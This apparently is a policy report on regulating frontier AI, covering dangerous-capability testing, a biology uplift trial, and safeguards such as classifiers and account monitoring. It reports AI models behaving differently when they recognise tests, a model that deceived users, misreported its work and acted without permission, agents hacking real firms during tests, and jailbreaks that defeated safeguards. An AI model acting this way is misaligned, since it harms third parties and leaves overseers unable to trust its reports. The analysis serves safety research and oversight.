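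Nuclear inspectors can focus on materials that are scarce and hard to make. The IAEA assumes that a country might build a bomb with about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or with highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Producing either takes a large industrial plant. Governments declare how much they have, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras.

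In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Inspections are only one reason, because alliances and diplomacy also discouraged many governments from building a bomb. There have also been serious failures. Inspectors visited Iraq regularly but did not discover its secret nuclear weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty that bans new nuclear powers and then tested a bomb in 2006.

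Advanced chips, on which Aguirre's proposed caps depend, are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. But every bomb needs its own uranium, whereas a developer needs most of its chips only once, to train the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer used to train it.

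Inspectors can also distinguish peaceful nuclear work from weapons work fairly well, because many power stations run on uranium far below bomb grade. Klyman and Piliero see no such dividing line in AI. The same model might help a chemist design a medicine and a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The history of nuclear power also gives reason to be wary of risk estimates based on little experience. A 1975 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that an American reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The country's commercial reactors had run for a combined total of only a few hundred years when a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. If the estimate had been right, the chance of an accident that early would have been only about 2 per cent. Yet the study had correctly identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major dangers. Numerical estimates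 of AI risk, like those Collman and colleagues want from developers, could likewise get the total risk badly wrong and still help engineers find the weakest safeguards.

### If AI came to resemble nuclear material

In June, Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems might, perhaps relatively soon, look less like aeroplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". He said they would then threaten humanity as a whole, not just public safety, and might need stricter rules than he was proposing. He did not say what those rules would be or how anyone would know when they were needed. He gave severe biological risk as an example of a harder danger, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much larger than one caused by a cyberattack.

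Regulating frontier AI like nuclear material rather than like aircraft would change the purpose of regulation. The FAA tries to make sure that an aircraft is safe, and then airlines around the world may buy as many as they like. No test could make plutonium safe to sell to the public, so governments decide who may possess it, and they count and guard it from production onward.

For AI, this would probably mean a licence to train a model as well as to release it, government protection of the weights, a register of large chip collections, and inspections that other countries could trust. Amodei's November principles would go partway towards this by letting the authorities block training. Developers could not publish the weights of such a model. But the public might still benefit from it, just as households use electricity from a reactor without handling its fuel. A company could keep the model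 under guard and sell only narrow services based on it, such as drug design.

Amodei used a nuclear comparison again in November. According to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), he called his proposed waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research "a control rod". In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes more than one further split on average, the reaction grows. Control rods absorb neutrons and can bring that average below one, so the reaction dies out.

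A waiting period is weaker than a control rod. It lengthens the time between generations of models, but each generation can still speed up research as much as before. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. Their estimate depends on a speculative model of how fast AI could improve itself. Even so, a regulator that wanted the equivalent of a control rod would need the power to stop the process altogether.

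### Biological laboratories and AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for laboratories. At biosafety level 1, scientists work with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. At level 3, they handle germs such as the one that causes tuberculosis, in rooms where the air flows inwards. At level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola, often in sealed suits with their own air supply.

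Anthropic's levels work similarly, with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. Level 1 covers systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. The extra protection Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 was its level 3 standard. The company left level 4 undefined at first because it could not yet say what precautions a model at that level would need.

This is a sensible way to plan for dangers that have not yet arrived. A microbe is in one respect a better comparison than an aircraft, because it can multiply and nobody can recall it once it has spread. But biologists usually know an organism's effects from infected people or animals before they assign it a level, while Anthropic has to infer a model's level from tests. More importantly, a laboratory keeps a dangerous virus inside, whereas Anthropic protects the weights of a level 3 model but sells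 access to it. Anthropic therefore also relies on filters on requests and answers, which have no equivalent in a biological laboratory.

Even strict containment can fail. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer named Janet Parker caught the disease and died. She worked at the University of Birmingham, above a laboratory that studied the virus.

### What carries over to AI

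| Question | Aircraft | Medicines | Nuclear material | Dangerous microbes | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the hazard measurable? | Yes, from accidents and failures of parts | Mostly, from side effects in patients | Yes, from the type and amount of material | Partly, from past infections | Only partly, and for dangers that testers think of |
| Do tests resemble use? | Closely | Fairly closely, though trials miss rare effects | Yes, because inspectors measure the material itself | Partly, through animal studies | Often not, because the uses are so varied |
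| Can it respond to being tested? | Not unless someone programs it to | No | No, though a government can hide it | No | Sometimes |
| Can it be copied? | Only in a factory | Only by manufacturing more | No, each bomb needs more material | Yes, it multiplies | Yes, as a computer file |
| Is there a record of past failures? | Long and detailed | Long and detailed | Long, but with few disasters | Long, but incomplete | Short, with no catastrophe so far |
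| Can it be recalled? | Yes, by grounding it | Yes, apart from doses already taken | Only if someone finds it | Not once it spreads | Yes on the developer's servers, no once others have the weights |

Independent testing carries over well to frontier AI because it does not require a long record of accidents. The 737 MAX and Volkswagen cases are also good evidence that manufacturers should not be trusted to test their own products. Testers need enough access to choose their own tests, as the West Virginia researchers did by driving Volkswagen's cars on the road.

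Ways of organising safety work also carry over to AI. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 75 per cent for governance, which includes audits and clear responsibility for decisions, but 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, while some of the methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. Seven of the 12 frameworks nevertheless scored zero on internal audit, which is long established. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

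Incident reports are useful even if nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Investigators needed only two crashes to understand what was wrong with MCAS. An AI company that read a single report of an agent escaping a test environment could likewise check its own systems for the same weakness. A confidential programme like NASA's would encourage engineers to report near misses that their employers might prefer to keep quiet.

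The power to withdraw a product may work even better for AI than for aircraft if only the developer holds the weights. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 worldwide within days of its launch, without having to track down any physical products. But the regulator has to be willing to act on an early warning.

Failure rates for frontier AI cannot be estimated as precisely as those in older industries. AI developers have no record comparable to millions of flights, and they replace their models before much experience can build up. If a regulator demanded proof of a one-in-a-billion failure rate, developers would either release no models or make up the numbers. The regulator could still ask for a rough estimate, but it should not give a passed test the same weight as an aircraft's certificate.

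## Whether testing finds dangerous models in time

A passed test is stronger evidence that a model is safe the more often the test catches dangerous models. Even a perfect test can't keep a model from people who would misuse it if the test is run after the developer has published the model's weights or a thief has copied them.

### From a score to a claim about risk

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how well a model performs tasks that could help someone cause great harm. In biology, the simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Testers might ask the model why a laboratory procedure went wrong and compare its answers with those of virologists. A high score shows that the model can answer such questions. Concluding that it could help someone carry out a biological attack requires several more inferences, any of which may be wrong.

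To show how much a model could help an attacker, a test score has to be close to the best the model can do, because an attacker may be more patient than the testers. The questions also have to cover what attackers find difficult. For example, someone whose cells keep dying because he contaminates them may still fail if the model explains the procedure perfectly. Finally, the attacker has to get useful answers out of the model, notice when they are wrong, and act on them, which only an experiment with people can measure directly.

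Even a good measurement of uplift isn't enough to estimate risk, because the expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. Suppose that 20 people a year tried to make a biological weapon and each had one chance in 10,000. On average, one would succeed every 500 years. If AI doubled each person's chance, one would succeed every 250 years. If AI also led ten times as many people to try, by making the project look feasible, one would succeed every 25 years. An experiment can help to estimate how much AI raises each person's chance, but not how many more people would try.

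In older industries, engineers write a safety case that sets out the reasoning from the evidence to the claim that a system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the safety cases that researchers have sketched for frontier AI. One sketch cites test evidence as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. It doesn't explain why the evidence supports the claim, so a reader who doubts the claim has no reasoning to check.

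### A trial with 153 novices

The largest experiment on how much AI helps people do biology in a real laboratory ran between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial measured how much the models could help, not how well the safeguards worked.

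For eight weeks, the participants worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced each sample.

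Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). This surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

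Only nine people finished, too few to show whether AI made a difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

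Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

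The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not make novices ten times as likely to succeed at this kind of work, but only weak evidence that the models had no effect. It provides no evidence about trained biologists, who can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. A real attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the tasks into a single project. AI might help with some of this, but the trial didn't test it. An attacker might also use the models better than the participants did, since 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work.

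### Why the novices failed

A better model might help the novices a great deal if they failed because the models gave them bad advice, but not much if they failed because they were clumsy. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to find out which explanation was right by studying the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that did the study with the research institute RAND.

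They looked at how people chose which pieces of DNA to assemble, a step that requires no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right pieces but only 12 completed the DNA task, so clumsiness looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many people had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate in the hands-on part was therefore 12 out of 29 (41 per cent), not 12 out of 56 (21 per cent).

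Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 avoid several of the mistakes that had misled the participants, and handle badly worded questions better. The 41 per cent figure may overstate what other novices could do, because people who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, that novices' lack of practical skill will keep them from succeeding however good the advice becomes.

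Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models by December 2026. AI already helps novices much more with purely digital work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The review also cites evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from manufactured DNA. Both findings make a larger effect in a new laboratory trial more likely, but they don't show how large it would be.

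### What a pass is worth

Companies usually decide whether to release a model on the basis of tests much quicker than an eight-week trial. An example with invented figures helps show how far a pass should reassure them. Suppose that 5 per cent of new models are dangerous. One test catches 70 per cent of the dangerous models and another catches only 20 per cent, while both clear 90 per cent of the safe ones. The table shows how each test would classify 1,000 models.

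| Result | Test that catches 70% | Test that catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that fail | 35 | 10 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 15 | 40 |
| Safe models that fail | 95 | 95 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it passes | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it fails | 27% | 9.5% |

If a model passes the better test, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 5 to 1.7 per cent, whereas passing the weaker test lowers it only to 4.5 per cent. A 1.7 per cent chance might be acceptable if the model could at worst embarrass its developer, but not if it could help start a pandemic.

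In general, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by (1 − *s*)/*c*, where *s* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *c* is the share of safe models that it clears. The better test multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.9, or one-third. Raising *s* to 95 per cent would reduce the multiplier to one-eighteenth, whereas raising *c* to 99 per cent instead would leave it near one-third. To make a pass more reassuring, testers should therefore focus on catching more dangerous models.

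False alarms also give companies grounds to dispute a failed test. Even with the better test, nearly three in four of the models that fail are safe. A company whose model failed could truthfully say that the alarm was probably false, and it would have a strong commercial reason to say so. A regulator would need either a second, more thorough test to settle the matter or a rule requiring the company to wait until it is settled.

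Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. This lowers *s* but not *c*, so a test that seems to belong in the first column of the table may belong in the second. The change is hard to see in the overall pass rate, which rises only from 87 to 89.5 per cent. Repeating the test may not help either. If two tests were independent and each caught 70 per cent of dangerous models, a model that passed both would have a 0.6 per cent chance of being dangerous. But a model that recognised the first test would probably recognise a similar second one.

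A pass also becomes less reassuring as models get more capable, even if the test stays just as accurate. If 20 per cent of new models were dangerous instead of 5 per cent, a model that passed the better test would have a 7.7 per cent chance of being dangerous.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results sometimes stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision. Tests of the model's behaviour prompted the decision, not tests of whether it could help make a weapon.

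*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes inaccurately described what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes acted without asking the user's permission and used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, did not name.

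GPT-6.1 Astra was also less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, an improvement customers would notice. Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and ensuring it did nothing unsafe or unauthorised. An agent that keeps trying after a refusal may finish more work, but it may also try to get past a deliberate restriction. A test that counted only completed tasks could have made the new model look better than the old one.

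OpenAI gave up a planned product the day before its annual developer conference, so the decision was more than symbolic. It shows that tests can find serious faults before release and that a company under commercial pressure may act on them, but not how often either happens. Outsiders hear about a model that fails, but they can't tell a dangerous model that passes from any other product until something goes wrong.

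OpenAI also decided for itself what counted as good enough. Jain said that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work, but without a published standard nobody outside the company can tell how far short it fell. Comparing a new model with an earlier one is useful when the new one is worse, but less so if both are bad or if each new model is only slightly worse than the last. A regulator could address this by setting a fixed limit, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions in a given set of tests.

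### Harm done during tests

Testing for a dangerous ability can give a model the chance to use it. To find out whether an agent can break into a network, testers give it tools and a target. If they also leave it internet access, it may attack somebody else. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, and other companies disclosed similar breaches soon afterwards.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by three AI companies that their models had hacked other organisations. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had hacked three organisations, which it did not name. In August, Meta said its Muse model had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing by Irregular, a start-up, after a set-up mistake gave the model internet access. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies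 in May during a test of its cyber abilities. It guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and other credentials in a public repository in the other two.

In all of these cases, an agent reached real targets when testers should have confined it to practice ones. At Meta, this happened because the test was misconfigured, not because the agent found an ingenious way out. Any tester can make such a mistake, including an outside specialist. A law that made testing compulsory would lead more organisations to run dangerous tests, so it should also set rules for containing them.

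Breaches of this kind can be very rare and so hard to find. Anthropic found its three by reviewing 141,000 test runs. If each came from a single run, that is about one run in 47,000, and a random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of finding one. Testers therefore need automatic monitoring that covers every run and can stop it. They should also be required to tell victims promptly. Google disclosed its breaches about four months after they happened, and only after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them.

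Good containment lets testers discover the same sort of behaviour without hurting anyone. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, was more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that the real target uses. Mint notes that the Institute's tests were simulations, so the model attacked no real systems.

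After the breaches, Anthropic published a paper on 13 November calling for tests in cybersecurity and other high-risk areas to take place in restricted environments, with real-time monitoring and safeguards against actions outside the test (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). In September, OpenAI had taken the blunter step of temporarily stopping evaluations of its most capable models with tools.

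A company that stops testing its models stops learning what they can do. Testing in a sealed environment is safer than testing on a real network, but it may be less realistic, and a model that can tell the network is artificial may not behave as it would on a real one. Testers could partly overcome this by building larger and more convincing simulations. This would cost more, but other companies should not have to suffer harm from a cheaper test.

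### Tests that models have outgrown

A benchmark can rule out a danger more easily than it can confirm one. If a model can't answer questions that any competent virologist could, it probably can't replace a virologist's advice. Companies could rely partly on this reasoning for years, but they no longer can, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the researchers who ran the novice trial. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists at solving problems in their own specialties. The trial later showed that high scores on such tests need not mean much help for a novice, so a high score leaves open whether a model is dangerous.

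Benchmarks have other weaknesses. Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that test questions may end up in a model's training data, in which case a good score shows only that the model has seen them before. A model may also find a shortcut to a passing score. Companies increasingly use other AI models to mark the answers, and these may overlook harmful information or prefer longer replies. When Anthropic tested a model's judgement of AI safety research proposals, the model agreed with experienced researchers in 60 per cent of cases. This result is a reason to have people check the marking, although judging research is different from spotting a dangerous answer.

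Anthropic recommends fresh and varied questions, specialists in the relevant subject, and tests that follow a whole conversation instead of a single reply. These would improve quick tests but would not show whether AI helps people in a laboratory. To measure that, the METR post calls for randomised trials at least twice a year, each covering several models. Companies would still run quick tests on every new model, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests.

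The main obstacle is time. Developers typically release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, but four people spent over a year preparing and running the novice trial, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way. Later trials should be quicker to organise because the researchers have already worked out how to run one. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million and two a year would cost less than 1 per cent of the revenue of even the smallest company that California's strictest rules cover.

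Trials every six months would make sense only if a company could correct a mistake after release. If a model gave novices more help in a trial than expected, a developer that runs the model on its own servers could tighten its filters. An open-weight developer could not, so it would need the results before release or would have to rely on evidence from a similar model. METR also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since filters for biological and similar dangers probably take months to build.

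More trials with novices would not test a more worrying possibility, that AI helps a team of experts design something new. A study of experts would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no established procedure for judging a novel design. Publishing it would also require more care, since a clear success might help people who intend harm.

### Testing before the model is finished

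Tests at the end of development leave little time to act on the results. Feakins and colleagues also think such tests are the wrong basis for claiming that a model is safe. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not merely because the aircraft don't crash in tests, which are only part of the evidence. Likewise, an AI developer that finds nothing wrong with a finished model has not shown that it built the model safely.

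Evaluators with access during training could start months earlier, which is one of the best arguments for the embedded evaluators that Amodei and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want. These evaluators could examine the training data, find out what behaviour the developer was rewarding, and test several versions of the model as it improved. If one version showed a sudden gain in dangerous biological skills, the developer could still change the data or the training method. The developer would also have less to lose by stopping then than after paying for the whole training run and announcing a release date.

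Inside access should improve the calculation too. An evaluator who saw how staff used the model every day could compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in tests. A difference would suggest that the test results were unreliable. But early access cannot replace later tests. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A model that seemed harmless halfway through training could become dangerous when the developer taught it to reason for longer or connected it to new tools.

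Anthropic has already given outsiders some access of this kind. KTVU reports that METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. Evaluators could hardly have learned this from a finished model. Faster improvement also makes early access more urgent, because test results go out of date sooner.

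## Whether safeguards stop deliberate misuse

When tests cannot rule out that a model is dangerous, the developer usually still releases it with added safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The public then depends on those safeguards to stop people who try hard to get around them. The five main kinds range from controls on the data a model learns from to records of what its users did.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

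Training data contains too much text for people to read, so developers use software to remove text about weapons. A program searches the data for suspicious terms, and a small AI model then checks the documents that contain them and selects which to discard.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, is the most thorough public study of this method. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and others on data without text about biological threats. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about knowledge useful for biological weapons, but did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text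 about biological threats, but the models regained little of it. This resistance is especially useful for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals.

Other filters have removed much less. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, filtering lowered a model's score on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance.

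O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. An agent with a web browser might find the missing text, so filtering works best for knowledge that is hard to find online. Their models were far smaller than frontier models, which might work out some missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering doesn't make a model refuse legitimate requests, but a vaccine researcher may get a worse answer because the model never learned the subject.

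### Training the model to refuse

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on many sample requests, rewarding it for declining the harmful ones and helping with the rest. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. But the harmful knowledge remains in the model, and it may still answer a harmful request that looks unlike the samples.

Some companies' safeguards work much better than others'. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test of ten chatbots by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in November and December 2025. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning shootings, bombings and assassinations. GMA Network reports that eight of the chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. Most of the companies could therefore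 have used existing methods to make their chatbots refuse far more often. However, the test shows what happens when a teenager simply asks, and a determined adult will keep trying after a refusal.

### Screening requests and answers

Developers can screen requests and answers with filters called classifiers. One classifier can check each request before it reaches the model, while another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. An attacker then has to find wording that gets an answer from the model without triggering either classifier.

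Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested this design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, had an AI model use it to produce sample requests and answers, and trained the classifiers on these. They then ran 10,000 machine-written attacks against one of the company's models. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary users' requests and increased the computation needed to run it by 23.7 per cent.

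*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes a successor that uses much less computation. A lightweight check examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and sends only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. Anthropic reports that the system adds about 1 per cent to the computation and wrongly refuses 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests. At that rate, a service that handled 10 million ordinary requests a day would refuse about 5,000 of them by mistake. Anthropic also reports that human testers found one serious weakness in 1,700 hours of attacks.

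Human attackers are a harder test than machine-written attacks because they learn from each failure. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the earlier classifiers in February 2025, four people got past all eight levels of the challenge within about a week. One of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that works for almost any forbidden question. Such a method is particularly dangerous because once a skilled person finds it, thousands of unskilled people can copy it.

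Classifiers also protect only against misuse in the subjects their developer trained them to recognise. They work less well against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, because legitimate and criminal requests about software often look alike.

### Checking who gets access

The developer can deal with that ambiguity by verifying a customer's identity and purpose before supplying its most dangerous model or switching off some of the filters. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and restricted Mythos to vetted organisations. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), the company has also turned away firms controlled from China.

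People who have not been vetted can still get access by obtaining a vetted organisation's password. An unauthorised group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company. The risk of a leak rises with each organisation given access. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18 per cent with 10 organisations and 64 per cent with 50. Limiting access to a few organisations reduces this risk, but it excludes many hospitals and utilities that could use the model to find their own security weaknesses.

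### Monitoring accounts

A classifier usually judges one conversation at a time, but a developer that keeps records can look for patterns across many. A request to list the computers on a network is ordinary, for example, but records might show that a user made the same request about 30 unrelated companies and then tried to guess their passwords. The developer can then close the account, warn the victims and use what it has learned to improve its classifiers.

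In September 2025, Anthropic's monitoring detected an espionage campaign that the company attributed to hackers backed by the Chinese government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*. The hackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of an operation against about 30 organisations, mainly by persuading the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Refusal training failed to stop them, and monitoring caught the campaign only after it had begun. By Anthropic's account, a few of the intrusions succeeded.

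A year later Anthropic published a report on further misuse. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* says the company blocked attempts at harmful work, including research that could have led to biological weapons. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* says several actors had used Claude for purposes from weapons development to fraud. Both can be true, since a company may close an account after the model has given some help. Neither article shows how many attackers the company missed, so we can't tell what share of them it stopped.

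### When several layers help

No single safeguard has to be perfect if the others catch what it misses. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90 per cent of attempts. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of attempts get through. If two of them always fail together, perhaps because the developer trained both on the same examples, those two work as one safeguard and 1 per cent of attempts get through. If all three always fail together, 10 per cent get through, the same as with one safeguard.

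Attackers can also try more than once. The table shows how quickly the protection weakens with repeated attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

| How the three layers fail | Share of attempts that get through | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 2% | 39% |
| Two always together | 1% | 18% | 99% |
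| All three always together | 10% | 88% | Nearly 100% |

Monitoring is therefore useful even if it never blocks a request. A developer that closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts, and can stop its owner from opening another, limits the attacker to the third column instead of the fourth. An attacker with many stolen accounts can get around this limit.

A universal jailbreak does more damage than repeated guessing because it defeats several layers at once. If 1 per cent of attackers have a jailbreak that works on every layer, at least 1 per cent will succeed, however well each layer stops everyone else. A developer would then gain more by adding a different kind of safeguard, such as an identity check, than by adding another classifier trained on similar data.

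Testers can also miss a danger by examining each weakness separately. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two flaws that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought other protections made the flaws harmless, but then found they could exploit the flaws by also hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It let an outsider take over an innocent user's session, but someone trying to misuse a model can combine weaknesses in the same way.

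### The government's covert test of four chatbots

On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that it had run that spring without telling the developers. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario of mass casualties and two to one of economic damage. All four at first refused, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got around these protections and obtained a usable attack plan from each in under 12 hours.

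The GAO judged the chatbots' attack plans "largely viable" after doing its own research, visiting sites and consulting experts. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the plans contained errors, and that the investigators changed some of their checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. They assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

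Four tests are too few to estimate how often the safeguards fail, as the GAO accepts. If investigators like these could defeat only half of such chatbots, they would still defeat all four about one time in 16. The result is still strong evidence that refusals on popular chatbots did not reliably stop a patient adult in the spring of 2026. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Kevin Walsh of the GAO drew a similar conclusion, saying that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies".

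The companies' monitoring did little to stop the investigators either. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and the GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault. Covert tests measure monitoring well because the tester knows exactly what the company should have found. Companies could pay outsiders to run such tests regularly.

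The test provides much less evidence about uplift. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison, like the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, would be useful but said it was outside the scope of its work. The investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, and OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate these from ChatGPT's contribution. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and avoid the police, though a chatbot that saves him weeks of research might still make him more likely to try.

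The result also doesn't show how well the strongest safeguards work. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), the GAO tested the consumer versions of Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash available that spring. Its scenarios involved neither cyberattacks nor the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 cover, so they may have tested little more than refusal training.

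OpenAI says its safeguards have improved since then, and that GPT-6 Astra generally refused more often or gave safer answers when given the requests behind 325 of the GAO's responses. Nobody outside the company has checked this, according to IBTimes UK. More importantly, replaying old requests is an easier test than facing a new attacker. The investigators chose each request in response to what the older model said, and they would have tried something else after a refusal from GPT-6 Astra.

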